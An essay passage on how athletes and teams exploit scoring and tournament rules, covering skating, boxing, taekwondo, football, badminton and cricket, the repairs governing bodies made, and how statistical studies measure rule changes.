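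But skaters plan for the rules in force. If both women had moved their three most valuable passes to the end, Zagitova's bonus would have been 2.71 and Medvedeva's 2.43. Medvedeva would then have won the free skate by 1.50 points, and the overall result would have been almost a tie.

The judges gave Medvedeva a higher mark for composition than Zagitova, 9.71 against 9.29. After weighting, the difference was worth about 0.67 points, and some or all of it may have had nothing to do with where the jumps were. Even if all of it was a penalty for an unbalanced programme, it offset well under half of what Zagitova gained from the bonus. Her layout can also be defended, because the bonus was a reward for jumping when tired, and she jumped seven times when tired without falling.

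The ISU's congress approved the limit in June 2018, effective from the following season. IFS Magazine's *New Season New Rules* suggested the name "Zagitova Rule". In the short programme, only the last jumping pass could earn the bonus. Skate Canada's *Application of Credit for Jumps Executed After the Halfway Point* (2018) put the halfway mark for seniors at 1:20 in the short programme and 2:00 in the free skate, and a pass before that mark earned no bonus even if it was among the last three. Tom Zakrajsek, a coach who supported the restriction, told Hersh that many choreographers had expected four bonus jumps in the free skate, so some families had to pay to have finished programmes changed.

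Skaters still use the bonus, but it is worth less. At a team event in 2024, Shin Jia of South Korea put her two most valuable combinations and a triple Lutz in the last three places, according to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2024). Her bonus was 2.46 points, about half of Zagitova's. Kamila Valieva of Russia, whom officials later disqualified for doping, did four jumping passes before the bonus began at the 2022 European Championships. One of them was her most valuable combination, worth 13.70 points, according to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2022). Moving it to the end would have earned her at most 1.37 more points, a small gain compared with the risk of falling.

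The limit therefore restored some balance without removing the incentive. The ISU has since also tried to give judgement a larger role. For the 2026–27 season it has reduced the free skate to six jump elements and added a choreographic spin, which the ISU (2026) says is meant to give skaters more creative freedom. Golden Skate reports that the spin needs only three revolutions, on one or both feet, with any number of foot changes.

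### National bias among judges

The ISU also responded to the 2002 scandal by hiding which judge had given which mark. Nobody could then check whether a judge had kept her side of a deal, but outsiders could no longer look for bias either.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz studied the effect of making judges' marks anonymous. While marks were public, he could compare a judge's mark for a compatriot with her colleagues' marks for the same performance. Anonymity made this impossible, but the names on each panel were still known, so he compared skaters' results with and without a compatriot judging them. That difference includes both the compatriot's own generosity and any favours she obtained from colleagues. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that his data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when marks were public, and 23 events from 2002 to 2004. Zitzewitz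 (2014) concluded in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly under anonymity.

The ISU restored judges' names from the 2016–17 season, saying this would make bias traceable. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* then compared each judge's scores with the average of the other judges' scores across more than 1,600 performances, and found that judges gave skaters from their own country 3.4 points more. BuzzFeed News (2018) put the figure at 3.9 for the 2018 Olympics and suggested that the bias might have changed at least two final placings.

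*Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026), the largest study of the named marks, uses scores from 620 judges at 172 competitions over ten seasons. It expresses each judge's bias as a percentage of a very good score in the same event. The home advantage averaged 2.43% in the first two seasons, 1.92% in the next period and 1.44% from 2021–22 onwards. The first fall came after two Chinese judges were suspended for bias at the 2018 Olympics and reviewers were given a new duty to report suspected national bias. The second coincided with more detailed reviews. Public marks probably helped by making these reviews and suspensions credible, but the study cannot isolate the effect of publishing names because the marking scale also changed in 2018 and the data do not include the anonymous years.

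A judge might favour compatriots innocently, because she shares their taste or knows their skating better. Liu and Shen tested this using competitions that draw the starting order at random. Taste and familiarity should not depend on when a skater starts, yet judges favoured compatriots who started early more than those who started late. Liu and Shen calculate that at least a fifth of the average advantage must have some other cause, which they argue is strategy. When a compatriot skates early, the judge does not yet know how many points the skater will need. Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals, but they marked down rivals who skated after the compatriot only if the compatriot was still in contention.

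Itemising the marks still left room for bias. The advantage was largest in composition and step sequences, where the marks were most subjective. It was about twice as large in ice dance, which has no big jumps, as in men's and women's singles.

Dropping the highest and lowest marks does little to reduce the effect of a judge's bias. Liu and Shen estimate that on a panel of nine, about 97% of a typical judge's bias remains after the trimming. A slightly inflated mark is often not the highest, so it stays in the average. When it is the highest, the system drops it but keeps an honest high mark that it would otherwise have dropped, so the average still rises.

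Such small biases can decide close events. At the 2026 Olympics in Milan, the ISU drew each panel of nine from a pool of judges. Liu and Shen simulated all 90,090 panel combinations the ice dance draw could have produced, and the French winners lost the title in 45% to 57% of them. Honest disagreement alone would have changed the winner in about a third of cases. In the men's and pairs events, where the winners led by more than ten points, no draw changed the champion.

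Evidence that judges trade favours is weaker than evidence that they favour their compatriots. Zitzewitz found that skating judges also gave higher marks to their fellow judges' compatriots, but this effect shrank substantially when Liu and Shen accounted for each skater's performance that season. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, found that ski jumping judges favoured their compatriots but found no sign that they traded favours.

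Choosing judges centrally, as ski jumping did, may also be a better remedy than trimming. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) centers on the contrast with figure skating. Ski jumping's international federation chose the Olympic judges and tended to pass over biased ones, whereas national federations chose the skating judges and tended to send biased ones. *ISU Congress 2026* (Slater, 2026) reports that the ISU moved in the same direction in June 2026, announcing that rankings of judges would determine appointments to the World Championships. Liu and Shen would go further and keep judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible.

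### Boxing: buttons and the one-second window

Boxing's scandal came at the 1988 Seoul Olympics. The judges gave the light-middleweight final to Park Si-hun of South Korea by three votes to two, although Roy Jones Jr. of the United States had landed 86 punches to Park's 32, according to a widely quoted count.

Swiss Timing (*Boxing Scoring System*) introduced an electronic scoring machine in 1989, and Olympic boxing used one from 1992. Each of five judges had a button for each boxer and pressed it on seeing a clean punch. A punch scored one point only if at least three judges pressed for the same boxer within a second. A corrupt judge could no longer declare a winner alone, because every point required at least two other judges to agree.

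Whether judges agree within a second depends on what they can see as well as on their honesty. They sit around the ring, and a punch to the body may be hidden from most of them. A boxer could even lose while ahead on every judge's count, as P. K. Muralidharan Raja, then secretary general of the Indian federation, acknowledged in *Introduction of New AIBA Scoring System*. Suppose Red lands ten punches, each seen by a different pair of judges, and Blue lands three that all five see. Each judge belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so each has Red winning 4–3. But none of Red's punches has the three votes needed to score, so Blue wins the bout 3–0.

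Boxers adapted by throwing single straight punches, which are easy to see. Raja wrote that a quick combination of three clean punches would probably have earned only one point, because the judges' presses ran together. Boxers and spectators could also follow the running score, so a boxer with a lead had good reason to stay out of range. These tactics broke no rules, but the system was now counting the punches that were easiest to agree on instead of relying on a judgement about who was boxing better.

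AIBA, then the world federation for amateur boxing, abolished the one-second window in 2011. Each judge now kept an independent count. For each boxer, the computer took the three counts that were closest together, averaged them and ignored the other two. AIBA also hid the score during rounds. National federations had to use the system from January 2012, according to the presentation AIBA (2011) prepared for them, which includes this example of one round:

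| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Two judges had Red ahead, two had Blue ahead and one had the round level. A plain average of all five puts Blue ahead by 0.6 points, but the official lead was four. The computer chose the three judges separately for each boxer, so it counted Judge 4's seven points for Blue and discarded the same judge's seven for Red. This repair removed the penalty for combinations but still counted punches, and it added a new way for the official score to distort the judges' scores.

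AIBA's president, Ching-Kuo Wu, had called the computerised system "impossible to manipulate", but RNZ reported before the 2012 Olympics that he planned to drop it after the Games, partly to bring amateur boxing closer to the professional sport. In 2013 AIBA adopted the professionals' "ten-point must" system. According to British Army Boxing's *Computer Scoring System* (2018), a judge gives ten points to the winner of each round and usually nine to the loser, or as few as six if the round was one-sided.

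The change let judges reward a body punch, a combination or control of the ring again. It also discards information about margins, because a narrow round and a fairly clear one both end 10–9. A boxer who narrowly wins two rounds and clearly loses the third will normally win 29–28. World Boxing, a newer international federation, still uses a ten-point system. Under the Government of Ontario's rules for amateur bouts, judges consider the number of quality blows, technical and tactical superiority, and competitiveness. A quality blow must have the weight of the body or shoulder behind it.

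The danger of the 1988 system returned along with its advantages. After disputed boxing decisions at the 2016 Olympics, an investigation led by the lawyer Richard McLaren concluded in 2021 that officials had manipulated bouts there.

Some competitions have tried to limit corruption by having a computer choose three of the five judges at random before each bout and counting only their scores. This makes bribery less reliable, but it can also help a briber who has only two judges. Three bribed judges always have a majority when all five count, but have one in only seven of the ten possible draws when three do. Two bribed judges, who could not outvote the other three if all five counted, have a majority in the three draws that include them both.

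### Taekwondo: scoring by sensor

Taekwondo went further and replaced judges with sensors for most scoring decisions. At the 2008 Olympics, judges missed a late head kick by Britain's Sarah Stevenson in her quarter-final against China's Chen Zhong, and officials reversed the result after watching a recording. The world federation, now called World Taekwondo, used electronic body protectors at its 2009 world championships, and the Olympics first used them in 2012.

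The protector contains impact sensors, and the fighters' socks contain magnets or similar markers that let it detect when a foot is close. The system awards points automatically when a foot hits the protector with more than a set force, which depends on the weight class. At first judges scored kicks to the head, but the headguards at the 2016 Olympics had sensors too. Judges continued to score punches and to award the extra points for turning kicks, in which the fighter spins before striking.

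Of the scoring systems in these sports, taekwondo's sensors are the closest to an automatic grader of the kind used in AI training. They apply the same test to every kick, immediately and without national bias. But they measure only a few physical quantities that normally accompany a good kick, and clubs can buy the same equipment and practise until they learn which contacts score.

A powerful kick usually comes from the back leg. It has further to travel, so the opponent has more time to see it, and a miss leaves the kicker exposed. The front leg is closer to the target, so fighters learned to hold it in the air, fend off the opponent with it and tap or push the protector just hard enough to score. Critics called this "foot fencing". In a clinch, some bent a leg around the opponent and struck the protector at angles of little use in a fight. A judge could have ignored such contacts as weak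 or clumsy, but the sensors counted them as valid kicks.

Raising the force threshold, the obvious repair, rejects more taps but also more clean, well-timed kicks that happen to land lightly. No single threshold can separate good kicks from pushes if the two sometimes produce the same force.

World Taekwondo relied largely on changing the prices instead:

| Technique | 2012 Olympics | Rules from 2017 | Rules from 2018 |
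|---|---|---|---|
| Punch to the body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kick to the body | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Turning kick to the body | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Kick to the head | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Turning kick to the head | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The 2017 change rewarded kicking over punching, but it also doubled the value of a tap with the front foot. A kick to the head had been worth three ordinary body kicks and was now worth one and a half. The 2018 change gave an advantage to turning kicks, which are hard to perform by pushing, but it did not change the value of the ordinary body kick, so a fighter who could score with that kick safely and often still had little reason to try anything else.

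The federation also gave some discretion back to referees. They can penalise fighters for blocking with a raised leg or for certain kicks in a clinch, and each penalty gives the opponent a point. These rules cover conduct the sensors cannot recognise, but a referee has to decide during a fast exchange whether a raised leg is an attack or a block. Coaches can request video review of some decisions, which slows the match but corrects errors like the one in 2008.

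In 2022 World Taekwondo replaced the running total over three rounds with a best-of-three format, which the 2024 Olympics used. Each round starts at 0–0 and the first fighter to win two rounds wins the match, so nobody can build a large lead early and protect it for the rest of the match. A fighter can also win two rounds 2–1, lose the other 8–0, and take the match with four points to the opponent's ten. The format makes a late comeback more likely, but a light kick that registers on the sensors still scores two points.

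## Tournament and match rules that rewarded losing or stalling

The problems in skating, boxing and taekwondo came from how officials scored performances. Tournament rules can cause problems even when officials score every match correctly, because competitors usually care more about reaching the next round than about winning a particular match. If a draw or a narrow defeat is enough to advance, trying for a better result only adds risk.

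Organisers can repair such rules by removing the benefit of losing or stalling. They can also make the benefit harder to obtain, by hiding information that competitors need or by threatening to punish them. Most repairs in football, badminton and cricket have been of this second, weaker kind.

### West Germany against Austria, 1982

On 25 June 1982, West Germany played Austria in Gijón, Spain, in the last match of their World Cup group. Two teams would advance. A win was worth two points, and goal difference separated teams level on points. Algeria, which had beaten West Germany in their opening match, had played its last group match the day before.

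| Team | Points | Goal difference | Goals scored | Matches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | +3 | 3 | 1 |
| Algeria | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | +2 | 5 | 1 |
| Chile | 0 | −5 | 3 | 0 |

A West German win by one or two goals would have sent both West Germany and Austria through at Algeria's expense. A draw or an Austrian win would have eliminated West Germany, and a German win by four or more goals would have eliminated Austria. After a three-goal German win, Austria and Algeria would have been level on goal difference, and goals scored would have separated them.

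Horst Hrubesch scored for West Germany after ten minutes. West Germany then needed only to keep its lead to advance, and Austria would still advance if it conceded one more goal. In the second half the players mostly passed the ball around in their own halves, and the crowd chanted for Algeria. The match had slightly more action than its reputation suggests, since an Austrian attack forced a desperate German clearance as late as the 77th minute. Almost all the players denied having an agreement, and they did not need one, because both teams knew from the standings that the score would put them through. FIFA ruled that neither side had broken any rules.

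FIFA had an earlier warning at the 1978 World Cup, when Argentina knew before playing Peru that it had to win by four goals to reach the final. Argentina won 6–0. From the 1986 tournament, FIFA started the last two matches in each group at the same time.

This would probably have changed the match in Gijón. Algeria led Chile 3–0 at half-time before winning 3–2. With Algeria three goals up and Austria one down, both would have had a goal difference of +2, and Algeria would have ranked higher because it had scored five goals to Austria's three. Austria would have had to attack until Chile scored in the 59th minute.

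The incentive remained after the change. Two teams may still have a result that suits both, but they have to settle for it without knowing how the other match will end. *Fixing Match-Fixing* (2018), a study of how the order of matches affects incentives, describes this as pressure from the unknown result. The pressure disappears if the result would suit both teams however the other match ends.

### Denmark against Sweden, 2004

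At the 2004 European Championship, Denmark played Sweden in the last round of group matches while Italy played Bulgaria at the same time. Two of the four teams would advance, and a win was by then worth three points.

| Team | Points | Goal difference | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4 | +5 | 5–0 Bulgaria, 1–1 Italy |
| Denmark | 4 | +2 | 0–0 Italy, 2–0 Bulgaria |
| Italy | 2 | 0 | 0–0 Denmark, 1–1 Sweden |
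| Bulgaria | 0 | −7 | 0–5 Sweden, 0–2 Denmark |

If Denmark and Sweden drew and Italy won, all three would have five points. UEFA, the European governing body, separated tied teams by their results against each other before overall goal difference. The three matches among these teams would all have been draws, so the number of goals each team had scored in them would be used to break the tie.

| Denmark–Sweden score | Sweden's goals | Denmark's goals | Italy's goals | Teams advancing if Italy won |
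|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Sweden and Italy |
| 1–1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Sweden, with Denmark or Italy |
| 2–2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Sweden and Denmark |

At Euro 2004, a draw of 2–2 or higher between Denmark and Sweden would eliminate Italy, no matter how many goals Italy beat Bulgaria by. The match finished 2–2, with Mattias Jonson equalising for Sweden in the 89th minute. Italy beat Bulgaria 2–1 with a stoppage-time goal but was eliminated without losing a match.

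The score is weak evidence of collusion. Sweden would have gone out if it had lost and Italy had won, so it had good reason to seek an equaliser, and the match was much livelier than the one in Gijón. But the simultaneous start did not protect Italy, because a 2–2 draw would eliminate it whatever happened in its own match.

The tie-break caused this. Under overall goal difference, which FIFA then put first at World Cups, Denmark would have finished on +2 after any draw, and Italy could have overtaken it by winning by three. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) covers all 15 situations that can arise before the last round when two teams advance from a group of four. With goal difference as the first tie-break, two opponents have a result that is certain to send both through in only one of these situations, when two teams on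 four points meet and the other two have one point each. The 2004 position, with points of 4, 4, 2 and 0, would have been safe. László Csató's *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) finds that choosing the order of the matches carefully barely reduces the opportunities for collusion.

A team may also have reason to settle for a draw when its opponent has nothing at stake. Before they met at the 2018 World Cup, France had six points and Denmark four, and neither of the other teams in the group could reach five, so a draw would secure first place for France and second for Denmark. The match ended 0–0, and Denmark's coach said his team "would have been stupid to open up a lot of space".

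### Third-placed teams at the 2026 World Cup

FIFA originally planned to play the enlarged 48-team World Cup of 2026 in groups of three, so one team in each group would have finished before the other two met, as Algeria had in 1982. According to *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (2023), the probability that some result on the last day would guarantee that both opponents advance is 50.2% in groups of three, compared with 12.2% in groups of four. FIFA switched to 12 groups of four, and Csató and Gyimesi think such research probably influenced the decision.

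The new format had its own weakness. The eight best third-placed teams advanced along with the top two from each group, so teams also competed for places with teams in other groups. FIFA could start the last two matches of one group together, but not those of all 12 groups. The Standard's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* pointed out before the last round that Scotland, in one of the earliest groups to finish, would not know whether a narrow defeat was enough, while Algeria and Austria would know exactly what they needed.

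Austria and Algeria each had three points when they met on 27 June, having beaten Jordan and lost to Argentina. Austria's goal difference was 0 and Algeria's was −2. Iran had finished third in another group after three draws, with three points and a goal difference of 0, and was waiting to see whether it would be among the eight third-placed teams to advance.

| Result | Austria | Algeria | Iran | Team eliminated |
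|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 4 points | 4 points | 3 points | Iran |
| Austria wins | 6 points | 3 points, −3 or worse | 3 points, 0 | Algeria |
| Algeria wins | 3 points, −1 or worse | 6 points | 3 points, 0 | Austria |

Algeria and Austria drew 3–3. Kabbour (2026) writes in *The Algeria-Austria Draw Left Football's Integrity in Question* that both teams kept the ball carefully and took fewer risks after Algeria made it 2–2 on the hour. In *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*, Skretta (2026) writes that Algeria seemed content to run out the clock. Riyad Mahrez then put Algeria ahead in the 93rd minute, which would have eliminated Austria, but Sasa Kalajdzic equalised in the 96th.

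Ralf Rangnick, Austria's coach, said the ending proved that the teams had not colluded (The Kathmandu Post's *Rangnick dismisses collusion talk after Austria, Algeria play out six-goal thriller* (2026)). The ending is good evidence against a firm agreement. Mahrez's goal could have given Algeria a harder opponent, since the group's runner-up had to play Spain, the European champions, while Algeria finished third and met Switzerland. But the late goals do not explain why, for the half-hour before them, both teams played as though 2–2 was enough. Kabbour reports that Iran's federation published no evidence of an agreement and that nobody expected FIFA to investigate.

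A closer parallel to Gijón came two days earlier, when Paraguay and Australia drew 0–0. The draw put Australia second and left Paraguay well placed to advance in third. The Citizen's *Paraguay and Australia serve up a snoozefest* describes two risk-averse teams, although it counts 19 attempts on goal, most of them Australian, and both coaches said they had wanted to win. The incentive of 1982 had returned in 2026, but it is harder to establish whether the teams acted on it, because cautious football looks much the same whether or not a draw suits both sides.

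Csató and Gyimesi estimate how often such matches should occur. They simulate the remaining games and compare two numbers for each team: how much a win would raise its chance of qualifying, relative to a goalless draw, and how much a defeat would lower it. A team for which the second number is larger should defend. For example, when Argentina met Poland in 2022, a defeat would have cost Argentina 72 percentage points and a win would have gained it 28. For Poland the figures were 69 and 0. (Argentina attacked anyway and won 2–0, and both teams went through.)

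In simulations, matches in which both teams should defend made up about 3.1% of last-round games under the old format and about 4.7% under the 2026 format. The last round also grew from 16 games to 24, so the expected number of such defensive matches rose from about one every two tournaments to slightly more than one per tournament. Matches in which neither team has much to play for also became more common, rising from less than a fifth to almost two-fifths. That increase came mainly from weaker teams in the larger field, but FIFA's move to head-to-head tie-breaks in 2026 added 5.6 percentage points.

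Admitting third-placed teams also improved some last-round games. A team that had lost its first two matches could still advance by winning the third, and matches in which both sides should attack became at least three times as common. But the change gave teams a new opportunity to stall. Csató and Gyimesi cite work by Medina, who found that teams draw more often when a draw suits them.

### Badminton at the 2012 Olympics

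*Tanking* means losing, or not trying to win, because a worse result brings a later advantage. North American leagues that give their weakest teams first choice of new players can encourage tanking for much of a season. In the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics, the incentive to tank arose in a single group match.

A pair from China and a pair from South Korea had each beaten the other two pairs in Group A. Both were certain to reach the quarter-finals, so their last group match would decide only who finished first. The winner would face the runner-up of Group C, normally the easier opponent. But a second Chinese pair had unexpectedly finished second in Group D, and the officials had fixed every place in the knockout draw in advance.

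| | If China finished first in Group A | If China finished second |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final opponent | Runner-up of Group C | Winner of Group C |
| Earliest possible match against the other Chinese pair | Semi-final | Final |

The Chinese pair could avoid its compatriots until the final by losing, which would give China a chance at both gold and silver. Its players served into the net and hit easy shots out, and the South Koreans did the same. In Group C, a second South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then tried to lose to each other. Officials expelled all four pairs for failing to use their best efforts and for conduct harmful to the sport.

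The players had violated a written duty to try, so their conduct was closer to a breach than Austria's and West Germany's had been. Such a duty is easy to enforce only when players make their intentions obvious. At the 2014 basketball World Cup, Australia led Angola 42–29 at half-time, rested its key players and lost 91–83. The defeat put off a possible meeting with the United States from the quarter-finals to the semi-finals. As Kendall and Lenten report, basketball officials investigated Australia and cleared it. A coach can always say that tired players needed a rest, and sometimes they do. (Australia then lost its next match by a point, so it gained nothing.)

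Kendall and Lenten point out that starting the last group matches together, as football does, would not have changed the leaders' position in badminton, because the bottom two pairs in Groups A and C were already out. Kendall and Lenten suggested drawing the quarter-finals after the group matches, and the Badminton World Federation adopted part of this idea for the 2016 Olympics. Group winners kept fixed places in the knockout stage, but a draw after the group matches placed the runners-up.

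If that draw had been used in 2012, the Chinese pair playing South Korea could not have known where its compatriots would end up, or where it would go itself if it lost. The gain from tanking would have been much less certain, though a pair that disliked its fixed place as a group winner could still have preferred to take its chances in the draw. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (Csató, 2020) briefly summarizes the theorems on this problem, including one by Vong showing that the problem is very hard to avoid when more than one competitor advances from a group.

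### Somerset's declaration and Australia's slow chase

The tie-break explains why Brian Rose declared Somerset's innings closed after one over on 24 May 1979. Somerset had nine points from three wins, and Worcestershire and Glamorgan had six each. If Somerset lost to Worcestershire and Glamorgan won its last match, all three would have nine, and only two would advance. The competition separated tied teams by bowling strike rate, the number of balls a side had bowled for each wicket it had taken.

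Somerset had the best rate and could damage it only by bowling a lot of balls for few wickets. Suppose a side has taken 27 wickets with 900 balls, a rate of 33.3 balls per wicket. Ten more balls without a wicket raise this only to 33.7, but a full innings of 330 balls with only three wickets raises it to 41. Rose declared at once, which ensured that Worcestershire needed only a few balls to win and gave their bowlers no wickets with which to improve their own rate.

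The declaration turned out to be unnecessary, because rain washed out Glamorgan's match and Somerset would have qualified even after an ordinary defeat. Somerset voted for its own expulsion under the spirit clause, and Derbyshire cast the only vote against.

One-day cricket has since prohibited declarations. The ban removed the option Rose had used but not the incentive, since a tie-break based on strike rate still favours a side that loses quickly. Banning declarations in all cricket would have been a mistake, because in longer matches declaring early is often a way to win. In December 1991, after rain had used up most of two days, the New South Wales captain, Geoff Lawson, tried to win by declaring his side's first innings before it had scored a run. He hoped to bowl Tasmania out again for a low score and chase a modest target, but his side finished 48 runs short.

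At the 1999 cricket World Cup, Australia won a match slowly for a similar reason. Three teams from each group of six advanced to a second stage, the Super Six, and kept only the points they had earned against the other teams that advanced. Australia had lost to New Zealand and Pakistan. If it beat West Indies and West Indies qualified ahead of New Zealand, Australia would carry forward two points. If New Zealand qualified instead, Australia would carry forward none.

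The tie-break was net run rate, which is the runs a team scores per over minus the runs it concedes per over. A team that is all out counts as having used all 50 overs. West Indies made 110 all out, so it scored 110/50, or 2.20 an over. The rate it conceded depended on how long Australia took to make 111. If Australia had won in 32 overs, West Indies would have conceded 3.47 an over, but Australia took 40 overs and four balls, which reduced the figure to 2.73.

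| Team | Points before | Points after | Net run rate before | Net run rate after | Net run rate if Australia had won in about 32 overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Indies | 6 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| New Zealand (one match left) | 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Australia scored no runs in the 29th, 30th and 31st overs, and its last 24 runs took more than 14 overs. As a result, New Zealand had to beat Scotland by enough to raise its net run rate from zero to above 0.50. Without the slow finish, the target would have been 0.38. Batting slowly also lowered Australia's own rate, but Australia stayed ahead of West Indies and would have done so even if it had batted until the 48th over. West Indies had no reason to object, although nobody has shown that the captains cooperated.

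The plan failed because New Zealand bowled Scotland out for a low score the next day, reached its target in 17 overs and five balls, and took third place. Australia entered the Super Six with no points, won all three of its matches there, tied its semi-final and won the World Cup.

Cricket World Cups carried results into a second stage through 2007. That year India went out after nine days, and television audiences collapsed. The next tournament had two groups followed by quarter-finals, a format that Kendall and Lenten explain as a way to keep India in the competition longer. The change also removed, apparently by accident, the incentive that Australia had acted on in 1999.

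### Cricket's rain rules

When rain shortens a one-day match, officials must set a new target for the side batting second. The oldest method kept the required runs per over the same. In a final in Sydney in January 1989, Australia made 226 in 38 overs. West Indies had scored 47 runs and lost two wickets when more rain cut its innings to 18 overs. Multiplying 226 by 18/38 gives 107, so the target became 108.

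West Indies had needed 180 runs from 31 overs and two balls, or 5.7 an over. It now needed 61 from 11 overs and two balls, or 5.4 an over. The required rate had fallen, and with eight wickets left for about a third as many overs, the West Indies batsmen could take far more risks. West Indies won easily. Captains could therefore gain by choosing to bat second when rain was likely.

The 1992 World Cup used a rule intended to correct this. For each over the second side lost, officials removed the first side's lowest-scoring over and subtracted its runs from the target. In the semi-final against England, South Africa needed 22 runs from 13 balls when rain stopped play for 12 minutes. Officials removed two overs in which England had scored almost nothing, so South Africa returned needing 21 runs from one ball.

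The repair had reversed the bias. It also penalized good bowling, because the better South Africa had bowled in its best overs, the less its target fell. But South Africa bore some of the blame. Its captain had chosen to field knowing both the rule and the forecast, and officials fined its bowlers for slow play that had cost England five overs at the end of its innings.

The statisticians Frank Duckworth and Tony Lewis devised the replacement, which cricket has used since 1997. Their method treats a side's remaining overs and wickets as its resources, and uses past matches to estimate what share of an innings' runs each combination is worth. If the first side scores 250 with all its resources and rain leaves the second side with 80%, the second side needs 200 runs (80% of 250) to tie and 201 to win. According to a widely quoted recalculation, South Africa would have needed five runs from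 the last ball in 1992 under this method.

This repair removed most of the advantage of batting first or second in a match that rain might shorten. It also gave both sides a par score, the total the chasing side needs to tie if play stops at that moment, so a side could benefit from play stopping at a particular time. At the 2003 World Cup, South Africa reached 229 against Sri Lanka as rain arrived. Its batsman thought this was enough to win and blocked the next ball. But 229 was only enough to tie, and South Africa was eliminated.

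Sussex used the par score more skilfully against Kent in June 2009. Kent was chasing 132 in 20 overs, the light was fading, and floodlights were unavailable. In the 11th over, Kent fell behind par for only the second time. Michael Yardy, the Sussex captain, immediately brought on a fast bowler from the darker end of the ground. The umpires judged this dangerous for the batsmen and took the players off. Sussex won by two runs with nine overs unplayed.

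A match report suggested that Yardy knew what he was doing, and the timing supports this. The calculation treated both sides fairly at the moment play stopped, but he could influence when that moment came, so he did not need to find a flaw in the formula. Making the formula more accurate would not have removed this opportunity, though better lighting would have.

### Friendlies and the FIFA ranking

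FIFA uses its world ranking to place teams in the World Cup draw, so a higher rank can bring easier opponents. From 2006 to 2018 the ranking rested on an average. A team received points for each match by multiplying three main numbers:

- 3 for a win, 1 for a draw or 0 for a defeat
- the importance of the match, which was 1 for a friendly and 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier
- the opponent's strength, which for most opponents was 200 minus their place in the ranking

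(A further factor for the teams' continents made a small difference.) FIFA averaged these points over each year and gave recent years more weight.

Suppose a team plays eight qualifiers in a year against opponents ranked 50th, winning six and losing two. Each win earns 3 × 2.5 × 150 = 1,125 points, so the team's average is 6,750/8, or 844. It then wins four friendlies against the team ranked tenth. Each of these wins earns only 3 × 1 × 190 = 570 points, so the average falls by 91 points to 9,030/12, or 753.

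Poland played only one friendly in the year before the October 2017 ranking, which determined the seeds for the 2018 World Cup. It ranked sixth and became one of the eight top seeds, while Spain, in eighth, missed out because Russia took one of the places as host. Playing so few friendlies helped Poland's ranking under the formula, whatever its reasons for doing so. At the tournament, Poland finished last in its group.

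In 2018 FIFA replaced the average with a running total based on the Elo system from chess. After each match a team's total changes by I × (W − E). I is the importance of the match, usually 10 for a friendly and 25 for a qualifier, and W is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. E is the expected result, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/600)), where d is the team's total minus its opponent's.

When a team with 1,600 points plays a friendly against a team with 1,500, its expected result is 0.595. It gains about 4 points for a win, loses about 1 for a draw and loses about 6 for a defeat. Winning a friendly can no longer lower a team's total, and declining to play one leaves the total unchanged.

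FIFA removed this incentive instead of asking teams to ignore it, and did so without requiring a minimum number of friendlies. A smaller incentive to avoid friendlies remains. If a team's points total accurately reflects its strength, its gains and losses from friendlies should cancel out on average. But a team that thinks its total overstates its strength can expect to lose points by playing, and may prefer to avoid friendlies until the draw. The ranking still matters enough to make this worthwhile. According to *On the non-uniformity of the 2026 FIFA World Cup draw* (2026), FIFA filled the top pot with the three hosts and the nine highest-ranked other teams, using the ranking of 19 November 2025.

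## What statistical studies of rule changes measured

Statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of games played under different rules, so their results don't depend on guessing one team's motives. Poland's light schedule before the 2018 World Cup draw, for example, looks like an attempt to protect its ranking, but the team may have had other reasons for playing few friendlies.

### Before-and-after and comparison-group designs

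The simplest design compares games before a rule change with games after it. If 30% of a league's matches were draws in the old season and 25% in the new one, the estimated effect is a drop of five percentage points. But this estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the seasons. Players get fitter, referees receive new instructions, and leagues often change several rules in the same summer.

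The timing of rule changes can also make useless ones look successful. Governing bodies tend to act after an unusually bad season, and the next season is usually more ordinary whether or not they act, an effect called regression to the mean.

A better design adds a comparison group that kept the old rule. Suppose draws fell by five percentage points in the league that changed its rule and by two in a similar league that did not. The estimated effect of the change is a drop of three percentage points. Economists call this method difference in differences. The estimate is right only if draws would have changed by the same amount in both leagues without the new rule, so it fails if something else affected just one of them. It can also fail if the leagues influence each other, for example by exchanging players and coaches.

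Teams that hear about a rule a year early may adapt before it takes effect. The "before" period then includes some of the rule's effect, which can bias the results of both designs.

### The NBA draft from coin flip to lottery

The National Basketball Association (NBA) gives its weaker teams early picks in an annual draft of new players to help them recover. Tanking, or losing on purpose to get a better pick, is unusually rewarding in basketball because each side has only five players on court and one star can transform a team. According to Fox Sports' *A history of the NBA draft lottery and its changes over time*, from 1966 to 1984 a coin flip between the worst team in each half of the league decided the first pick, and the other teams chose in reverse order of their records.

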